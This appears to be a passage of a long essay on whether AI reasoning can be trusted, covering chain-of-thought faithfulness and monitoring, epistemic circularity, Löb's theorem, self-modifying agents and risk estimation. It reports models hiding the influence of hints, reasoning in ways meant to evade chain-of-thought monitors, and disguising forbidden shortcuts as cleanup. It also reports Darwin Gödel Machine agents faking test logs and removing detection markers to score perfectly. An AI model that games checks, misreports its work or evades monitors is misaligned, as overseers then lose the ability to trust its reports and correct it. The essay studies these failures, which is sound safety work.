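It is also disputed whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. Exame describes a 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. For example, a hint pointing to answer C might lead a model to look for considerations in favour of C, write them down, and then choose C because of them. The steps would be a true account of part of the process. But someone deciding whether to trust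 the model's other answers would still want to know about the hint, because a misleading one might have produced an equally fluent case for a wrong answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested for unfaithfulness without planting cues in the prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, so that one answer in each pair must be yes and the other no. One pair asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It often answered no to the second as well, arguing that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Someone who saw only one of these arguments might be persuaded by it, but together they suggest that the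 model leaned towards "no" and that its reasoning left this out.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was much more accurate on one question than on the other, and if its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on about 13% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04% (two pairs). Earlier versions of the study reported rates from 3.2% to 19.6%, before the researchers improved their filter for ambiguous questions. They acknowledge that a question's wording may affect which facts a model recalls, which could explain some of the remaining cases. It could not explain all of them, because some models used the same facts for both questions and changed only the argument.

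The 0.04% is compatible with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poor result on the hint test because the two studies counted different things. Chen and colleagues counted only cases where a hint had already influenced the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, and on nearly all of them the model showed no such bias for its reasoning to leave out. The low figure is therefore reassuring about ordinary factual comparisons, but it is little evidence of what the reasoning would contain if something did sway the model.

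Another approach is to change the reasoning itself. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes cutting a chain of thought short after each sentence and asking for the answer at that point. Once the answer stops changing, the remaining sentences probably justify a conclusion the model had already reached. Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on answers to math questions. In other experiments, models performed well after researchers replaced the reasoning with irrelevant text or rows of dots.

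Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist whose laboratory ran some of these experiments, concludes that people should stop treating reasoning text as a record of thinking. He compares it to muttering to jog one's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses much of the critical research as based on obsolete models and says that current ones reason as a human would. The experiments with dots show that reasoning text can help a model without meaning anything, but they don't show that this is usually how it works in the best models. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because the leading American companies don't publish their models' raw chains of thought.

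Arcuschin and colleagues reach the more modest conclusion that stated reasoning is better for discounting answers than for certifying them. This seems right for reasoning that falls short of a proof. A contradiction or an invented fact is a good reason to doubt an answer, however the model reached it. Finding no flaws is a weaker reason to trust the answer, because the text may leave out what led the model to it.

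### Reading chains of thought as a safeguard

A model's stated reasoning can help reveal misbehaviour even if it leaves things out. Korbak, Balesni and a large group of colleagues from AI companies, universities and the British government argued this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), and recommended that developers use automated monitors to read models' reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Models that exploit flaws in their tests have often written things like "Let's hack" first, and a monitor that checks only their actions may miss the exploit.

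Their defence of incomplete reasoning starts from how a transformer works. The model produces each word or part of a word by running a calculation through a fixed stack of layers, in order. A later layer can send its results back to an earlier one only through the text, which the whole stack reads when it produces the next word. If a task requires a longer sequence of dependent steps than one pass through the stack allows, some intermediate results must therefore go through the text. People can understand those results by default, because models learn from human writing.

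The argument applies only where a model cannot do the task without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to do so, which a model could lose. They acknowledge that a model could learn to give words private meanings, or could write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part within a single forward pass. They add that some serious harms may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely entrust AI systems with important decisions.

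A model rewarded only for its final answer has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look acceptable, which may be why it sometimes writes "Let's hack". If developers start rewarding acceptable-looking steps, the model may learn to write them and still cheat. Training on steps helps when a reader wants a proof, but it could make the steps a less reliable report of how the model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out such training, because it might also make models reason more safely, but they ask developers to measure its effect on monitoring first.

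Some evidence supports the argument from necessity. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which sufficiently difficult tasks forced models to reveal their reasoning. Chains of thought also helped in the investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, reading them was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened.

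More evidence comes from tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in which a second model monitored Astra on a range of tasks. The monitor had to judge whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer or, in other tasks, whether Astra had taken a forbidden shortcut. It saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. It did substantially better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions. But the card's main finding is that monitoring has become harder. On average, across most lengths of reasoning, Astra's chains of thought were less informative to the monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

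Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were often short or empty, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer ones, as the argument from necessity would predict. But in two sets of tasks, Astra's longer chains of thought were still less informative. In one, a set of medical questions, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. In the other, a set of programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a rule.

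OpenAI also tested Astra under instructions to evade monitors. Astra sometimes succeeded, but it did not seem able to hide reasoning that a task required. If that is right, the remaining danger is mainly in harmful tasks that a model can do without writing out much reasoning. The number of such tasks may be growing, since OpenAI reports that Astra seems to need to write out its reasoning less, and also tends to do so less.

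Design changes could make the set larger still. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reports that part of Astra runs the same block of layers several times before writing anything. This technique, called recurrent depth, saves computing power, but it also lets a model take more successive steps without writing them down. That weakens the premise that long reasoning must pass through the text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to become harder for other reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, answered that other companies might go further and called for an industry-wide standard. Both men co-wrote the 2025 case for monitoring.

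Even legible reasoning can mislead a monitor. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card for the newer model doesn't include the number of records or an explanation for the worse result. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. The monitor may also have accepted innocent explanations given in the reasoning.

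OpenAI found the reverse in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, where access to the reasoning helped. As a precaution, a monitor could judge the actions once without the reasoning and once with it, and flag the record if either judgment raises an alarm. In the institute's simulation, this rule would have missed at most 19% of the violations. It would also produce at least as many false alarms as either judgment alone, which people would have to investigate.

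## Can a reasoner justify trust in its own reasoning?

A reasoner that checks its own method shares all of that method's blind spots, while a monitor that reviews a related model may share some of that model's.

### Checking a gauge by reading it

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave a simple example in 2000. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. The gauge is very reliable, but she has no evidence of this. To find out whether it is reliable, she looks at the gauge, sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She writes down that the gauge read "full" when the tank was full, and counts this as a success. After doing this for ten days, she has a perfect record, from which she infers that the gauge is reliable.

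Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge's reliability. Her record would have been just as perfect if the gauge had been stuck on "full", so the record is not evidence that the gauge works. A dipstick would help, because its readings would soon differ from those of a stuck gauge.

William Alston described the general problem in 1986 and called it epistemic circularity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains his main example, an argument that perception is reliable. Someone collects many beliefs that came from looking and listening, checks how many were true, and finds that nearly all were. But the only way to check them is to look and listen again. The argument isn't logically circular, because its conclusion is not one of its premises. However, anyone who kept having to defend the premises would eventually have to appeal to the reliability of perception.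 Alston argued that arguments for the reliability of memory, introspection and reasoning have the same problem.

As a reliabilist, he held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion because, if perception is reliable, the premises are justified even if nobody has shown that it is reliable. But he admitted that this is "a stone instead of bread". If crystal-ball gazing were reliable, a gazer could use the crystal to confirm past predictions and produce an equally good argument. Neither argument helps someone decide between perception and crystal balls.

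The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a circular argument might justify a belief for someone who has no doubts but fail to persuade someone who does. This is a reasonable account of debates with sceptics, but it explains less about Roxanne's case, where nobody doubts the gauge and she still seems to have gained nothing. Vogel and Richard Fumerton took this kind of case as a reason to reject reliabilism.

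Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory that lets a source give people knowledge before they know the source is reliable. In one of his examples of what he calls "easy knowledge", a table looks red to someone, so she concludes that it is red. She then infers that it isn't a white table under red lights, since a red table isn't white. Each step looks fine, but she has ruled out misleading lighting without checking the lights.

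The obvious remedy, requiring people to know that a source is reliable before it can give them any knowledge, would prevent them from gaining any. To find out whether a source is reliable, they must know that some of its results are true. If they check those results with another source, they must first know that the other source is reliable. Since they have a limited number of sources, they must eventually return to one they have already used. Ancient sceptics knew this as the problem of the criterion. Some philosophers reply that people can know that perception is reliable without inferring it from anything, or that they are entitled to rely on it without evidence. The encyclopedia finds both replies problematic and concludes that there seems to be no completely satisfactory solution.

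Roxanne can avoid her circle by buying a dipstick. People have no comparable way to check perception as a whole.

### Arguing for a rule of argument

An argument for a method may face this difficulty too. It doesn't depend on counting successes, but it has to use some rule of inference, and someone may ask what justifies that rule.

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) illustrates why adding premises cannot help someone who never uses a rule to get from premises to a conclusion. The Tortoise accepts the premises that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but it declines to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees, writes this down, and still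 declines to draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs a fourth premise, that if the first three are true then the conclusion must be true, and so on without end.

Achilles needs modus ponens, the rule that allows people to infer Q from P and "if P then Q". People can try to justify the rule as follows. Suppose that P and "if P then Q" are both true. If a conditional and its first part are both true, its second part is true. So Q is true. The last step uses modus ponens. Philosophers call such an argument rule-circular because it uses the rule it is meant to support, though the rule's reliability is not one of its premises.

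Paul Boghossian defended some rule-circular arguments in the early 2000s. He held that such an argument can justify belief in a rule if the person was already entitled to use the rule, and that people are entitled to use modus ponens because reasoning that way is part of understanding the word "if". He had to restrict this claim because of "tonk", a word the logician Arthur Prior invented in 1960. Its rules allow anyone to infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". A person who follows them can go from "snow is white" to "snow is white tonk the moon is made of cheese", and then to "the moon is made of cheese". Someone who reasons with "tonk" can defend these rules with a rule-circular argument too, so Boghossian excluded defective concepts from his claim.

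Timothy Williamson objected that experts can understand "if" and still reject modus ponens. The logician Vann McGee had published an apparent counterexample in 1985. Before the 1980 American presidential election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson, a Republican running as an independent, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. By modus ponens, if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But if Reagan didn't win, Carter was much more likely to win than Anderson. Many philosophers think McGee's example fails, but he clearly understands "if", so Boghossian needs another explanation of why people are entitled to the rule.

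Induction raises the same problem, because both induction and its opposite support themselves. People who expect the future to resemble the past can infer that their method will continue to work because it usually has, while people who expect the opposite can infer that their method is about to succeed because it has always failed.

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argues that people have to examine their reasoning methods with the methods they already have, because they have nothing else to use. The purpose is to improve the methods, not to persuade a mind that starts with none, which no argument could do.

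Such an examination can reveal real faults. In a well-known illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. People can expose the illusion by measuring each line with a ruler, even though they read the ruler by eye, because the two uses of eyesight disagree. Similarly, if Roxanne's gauge rose from a quarter to full during a drive without stops, she would know that something was wrong without using a dipstick. Finding no conflict is much weaker evidence that a method works, since a stuck gauge also gives consistent readings. Yudkowsky's reply therefore seems right as advice, but it gives a reasoner better grounds for distrusting its methods than for trusting them.

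### Löb's theorem

Logicians can prove how far certain reasoners can justify trust in their own reasoning. One such reasoner is a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Logicians can assign a code number to every statement and every proof, so T can express claims about what it proves as claims about numbers. T ⊢ φ means "T proves φ", and □φ is the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a proof of φ in T.

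In 1955 Martin Löb proved that:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ outright.

Suppose T could prove that whatever it proves is true. Then it could prove □φ → φ for every φ, including the false statement 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove that whatever it proves is true.

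The theorem has a surprising consequence for Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians readily accept that if the conjecture can be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic, it is true. But that if-then statement can be proved from those axioms only if the conjecture itself can be.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability. Kurt Gödel's methods make it possible to construct L so that T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). The argument then has four steps.

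1. If there is a proof of L in T, then T can verify it, so T proves □L. T also proves □L → φ, because that is equivalent to L, and so it proves φ. This reasoning is simple enough to formalise in T, which gives T ⊢ □L → □φ.
2. Assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this gives T ⊢ □L → φ.
3. That statement is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
4. Since T proves L, it also proves □L. By step 2, T ⊢ φ.

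Löb's theorem is no reason to doubt arithmetic. Mathematicians trust the usual axioms because they understand why the axioms hold for the whole numbers. They don't need the axioms to prove their own consistency. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid similarly argued that asking a man whether he is honest is useless, because he will say yes either way.

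Logicians can build a stronger system by adding to T, for every sentence φ, the axiom that if T proves φ, then φ is true. But the stronger system can't prove all the corresponding statements about itself.

### An agent that must approve its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) describes a consequence for AI systems that rewrite themselves or build replacements. The paper calls an agent "tiling" if the agent would approve building agents much like itself, so that its design repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

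Suppose an agent controls the gates of a reservoir and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. T now includes a description of the reservoir as well as arithmetic. One possible action is to hand over control to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T, but runs on a faster computer. The successor will face storms that nobody can predict now, so the agent can't check its future actions one by one. (If it could, it would hardly need a successor.) It has to reason in general terms:

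1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Therefore, T proves the safety of every action that the successor will take.
3. Therefore, every action that the successor will take is safe.

The proof fails between lines 2 and 3, where the agent needs to prove in T that if T proves an action safe, then the action is safe. Löb's theorem allows this only for actions that T can already prove safe, and the agent doesn't know which actions those will be. So it cannot approve the successor, which reasons exactly as it does, or even an identical copy of itself.

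The agent can avoid the obstacle if its successor uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus axioms stating that whatever T₁ proves is true, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, because the step from "T₂ proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe" is an axiom of T₃. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the axiom is about proofs in T₂, not proofs in T₃ itself.

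The drawback is that the chain eventually ends. An agent using T₃ can approve a successor using T₂, which can approve one using T₁, which can approve one using T. The last agent cannot approve any successor of this kind. If the reservoir gets a new computer every five years, a chain that starts at T₁₀ lasts fifty years. Logicians can define higher systems, ranked by infinite numbers called ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain still ends.

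Each successor can also prove fewer theorems than its predecessor. In one mathematical game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching hydra, which grows new ones. Ordinary arithmetic can prove, for each particular height, that the player always beats hydras of that height, but it cannot prove the general statement that this holds for every height. The system one level up can, so an agent at the bottom of the chain has lost mathematical knowledge that its ancestors had.

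Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways to continue the chain forever without going below a fixed strength. In one, each system endorses the next only as long as a certain condition holds, which it always does, though the systems cannot prove this. The systems also prove that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which is almost certainly false, so nobody would want a working agent to reason this way. Fallenstein and Soares later showed that some proof-based agents can tile in environments about which they can prove certain convenient properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) gives one class of such environments.

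Some researchers have turned from proof to probability, where Löb's theorem does not apply in the same way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that choose whatever they expect to turn out best. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance.

Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could have chosen the modified behaviour from the start. They find this unsatisfying because no realistic agent decides everything at once, and an agent that did would have no later decisions to trust.

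An agent that makes its decisions one at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button on two occasions, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it does better to press red on this one, even though it would get more by pressing green both times. To prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself, Demski and colleagues assume that it never fails to coordinate with itself in this way. They point out that the agent then trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They then weaken the assumption, but describe their results as preliminary.

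### Logical inductors

Probability helps more when a reasoner's questions are purely mathematical. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day, while a separate, slower process proves theorems. The algorithm has to give high probabilities to statements that the process will eventually prove, preferably long before it proves them. It also learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a digit far along in π is a 7, if there is no quick way to work out that digit.

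The probabilities work like prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. The traders are computer programs whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount of money.

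This condition leads to a form of self-trust. Suppose the inductor priced an endless series of statements at 30 cents each, although its later prices for them were predictably about 70 cents. A trader could buy each share at 30 cents and sell it later at 70, making 40 cents each time. The trader's profits would be unlimited, which the definition rules out, so the inductor must eventually stop making this mistake. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that its later self will give a statement a probability above 70%, it now gives the statement a probability of at least about 70%.

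The inductor's trust in its future beliefs has to be approximate. A sentence can state that the inductor's probability for that very sentence on some later day will be below 50%. If the inductor could suppose exactly that, it would have to conclude that the sentence is true and give it a probability of 100%, but deferring to its later self would require a probability below 50%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the self-trust property therefore gives the inductor access to its future beliefs only with limited precision. Its probability for the sentence settles so close to 50% that no trader can profit from guessing whether it will be above or below 50%.

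The guarantee holds only in the limit because the definition forbids unlimited profits but permits any finite amount. If the inductor's first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because traders could make only a finite amount of money on those days. A user who consults it on any particular day therefore has no guarantee that its self-trust is justified yet. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm wastes resources and that their bounds on how quickly the good properties appear are poor. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

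Unlike Roxanne, a logical inductor has an independent check, because a separate theorem-proving process decides what the shares are worth. If the inductor's prices were consistently wrong about statements that the process settles, traders would profit. But nothing in the market checks the process itself. The inductor learns to be confident that the process will produce no contradiction within any given computable number of steps, but this doesn't prove that it never will.

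People would be unwise to defer to their future selves even to this limited extent. *Legitimate Deliberation* points out that your future self will have forgotten things you know now, and may be drunk or exhausted. The danger is greater for an AI system that people continue to train. If it endorsed all its future beliefs, however it came to hold them, it could manipulate its trainers into approving of the manipulation, and then treat their approval as evidence that it had acted well. A logical inductor can't do this because it has no influence over the process that supplies its theorems.

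### Proof of benefit in the Gödel machine

Some designs also let a system act on its judgment of itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a measure of success that accounts for the computing resources used. One sample axiom describes how a 64-bit counter in the processor increases and explicitly excludes overflow, the kind of case that Bentley's proof of binary search missed.

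The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now leads to more expected success than leaving the code as it is. If the code stays as it is, the search continues, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the measure of success.

The machine misses every improvement that it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber accepts that, by Gödel's theorems, even a machine with unlimited time would miss some improvements, and that a real machine would also miss those whose proofs were too long to find. He was not worried, arguing that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". Löb's theorem also seems to cause trouble if a rewrite would replace the proof searcher. Showing that the new searcher's future rewrites will be useful appears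 to require the same step from "provable" to "true" that stopped the reservoir agent.

The worst practical problem is that hardly any useful change to an AI system comes with a proof that it helps. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding a testing tool to a programming agent. Whether this seemingly obvious improvement helps depends on how the underlying language model was trained, and the tool may just confuse the model. They concluded that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice, and built a system that tries changes out instead.

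### Benchmark scores in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one programming agent, made up of a language model and code that gives the model tools and instructions. The model stays fixed while the code changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent analyses logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and keeps it in the archive if it can still edit code. Low-scoring versions stay in the archive because a change that lowers the score at first may lead to a better one. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their parents.

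After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the full-set score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains came from changes such as making the editing tools more precise and attempting a problem several times before choosing the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with other models and on the benchmark not used to develop them.

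| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| All of Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent using o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

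The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% is expected, because the winner was chosen by its results on only 50 Polyglot tasks. Still, most of the gain remained on the full benchmark. The agent from the SWE-bench search did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot, so many of its improvements were general. The Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 percentage points on SWE-bench.

These are real improvements that a Gödel machine could not have adopted, and they count against Schmidhuber's remark that people can't do much without a proof. But a higher score is evidence only about what the benchmark measures. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could make those properties worse.

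They also assumed that an agent that is better at programming tasks is better at improving itself, because improving itself is a programming task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent can score well on such tasks but produce poor descendants. They therefore rated each agent by the scores of its descendants, and found better agents with less computing time. Under certain assumptions, a system with the exact rating could do what a Gödel machine would do, but a real system has to estimate the rating from the descendants it has tried.

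*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, reports that an agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. The log then became part of the text that the agent worked from, and it went on as if its changes had passed. This resembles Roxanne's procedure, since the agent relied on a record that it had produced without checking anything. The benchmark scores did not depend on these logs, because the researchers' own system ran the benchmark tests.

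The researchers then asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix the problem. They put special markers in the agents' records of tool use, wrote a function that used the markers to detect fake results, and told the system to improve its score on that function. In many cases it found real solutions, but in others it removed the markers, which the instructions forbade, so the function found no fake results. One agent produced this way got a perfect score. Sakana AI says the researchers caught this because the archive keeps a history of every change.

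In the Darwin Gödel Machine, then, only the tests give any assurance that a change is an improvement, and a test that the agent can alter detects very little. Its agents could not change how the system maintained the archive or chose which of them to modify next. Zhang and colleagues left such changes for future work, and suggested that an unmodifiable part might evaluate the rest and halt it if necessary. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes more recent systems, including Hyperagents, that can also modify their procedure for making modifications. If agents could rewrite the scoring as well, a rising score would be no better evidence than Roxanne's ten days of notes.

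## How likely is a convincing argument to be wrong?

Suppose physicists publish a safety study that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Their figure is right only if their argument is sound, and anyone deciding whether to run the risk must also allow for the chance that it isn't. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

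P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The physicists have estimated only that one term, as one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. Suppose also that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, say one in a thousand. The first product is just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the physicists had called the catastrophe impossible, the total would still be one in a million.

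A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the study claims, but a risk of one in a billion can't be overstated by much, while it could be understated by a great deal. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Someone who learns that the model has a bug should move back towards what they would have believed without the model, which might be a 50% chance. So if a reader is only 99% sure that an argument is sound, it can reduce their estimate of a risk by a factor of at most about a hundred. A given player's chance of winning a fair-looking lottery with a billion players needs no such correction, because even if the lottery is rigged, it is no more likely to be rigged for that player than for anyone else.

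### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory may be inadequate, the model that applies it to the case may be inadequate, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is a theory of gravity, the model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation works out their paths. The theory need not be strictly true, since Newton's is good enough for many purposes. If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are all right, then

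P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

With a 99% chance for each, the argument has about a 97% chance of being sound.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the way heat travels through it. The true age is about 4.5 billion years. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from inside, so more care with the model or the arithmetic would not have corrected his estimate. If a physicist left out radioactivity today, that would be an error in the model.

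The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test made that second kind of error in 1954. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They were experts who understood the relevant physics and knew that the stakes were high, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

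Calculation mistakes can be much more mundane. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues also count the overflow bug in binary search as a calculation mistake.

### How often arguments fail

To use the formula, people need a rough estimate of how often similar arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues collected figures from medicine, statistics and office work. Two more recent sources give figures for mathematics. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers translated the main statements of 50 papers from a leading journal into a formal language. They found that seven of the papers left out an assumption without which the stated theorem is false. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports the results of Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath, a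 set of 350 hard problems that experts wrote to test AI systems.

| What people examined | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | Retractions | 0.006% |
| The same papers, if every journal had as much scrutiny as the top ones | Estimated retractions | 0.1–1% |
| Drug doses in hospitals | Wrong doses | 1–2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | Flawed results | About 11% |
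| Papers in the *Annals of Mathematics* | Missing assumptions | 14% |
| FrontierMath problems | Errors | 42% |
| Spreadsheets in real use | Errors | About 88% |

The highest rate is about 14,000 times the lowest, largely because people were counting different things. A journal retracts a paper only after someone notices a serious problem, so retractions understate the number of serious flaws. Some retractions are for misconduct, but 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors. The missing assumptions in the *Annals* papers were mostly trivial, and a specialist would probably have supplied them without noticing.

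Someone assessing a safety study therefore has to choose a reference class, just as someone using a track record has to choose a description of the method. In the example above, the flawed-argument term would be about six in a hundred million using the retraction rate, and about one in seven thousand using the *Annals* rate. But a reader who counts trivial flaws should also lower the chance of disaster given a flaw, because most trivial flaws don't change the conclusion. The product of the two probabilities is therefore less arbitrary than either one alone, though still very rough.

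### The argument for the Brookhaven collider

Ord and colleagues applied their approach to particle colliders. In 1999 the Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people worried that the collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing "strange" quarks. Theorists did not expect strangelets to be both stable and negatively charged, but if they were, one might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter, eventually consuming the Earth.

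The standard reply was that the Moon has survived billions of years of hits from cosmic rays, fast particles from space, some with more energy than the collider could produce. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out that the collider's beams would meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon, whatever it creates flies off at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up in its next collision. The Moon's survival might therefore be no evidence about slow strangelets.

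So Dar and colleagues looked for head-on collisions in nature. Cosmic rays occasionally hit each other in space. Any slow strangelets they produced would stay in the surrounding gas and end up in new stars, which would then explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues calculated from this that fewer than one collision in 10¹⁹ produces a dangerous strangelet. The collider would make about 20 billion collisions a year, so the risk was below two in a billion per year.

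Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a one in ten thousand chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. That is 1.5 million times the estimated annual risk. Possible errors therefore contributed more to the risk than the figure Dar and colleagues calculated, unless the chance of disaster given an error was below one in 1.5 million. However, Dar and colleagues chose pessimistic values throughout, so their limit would have held despite many small errors.

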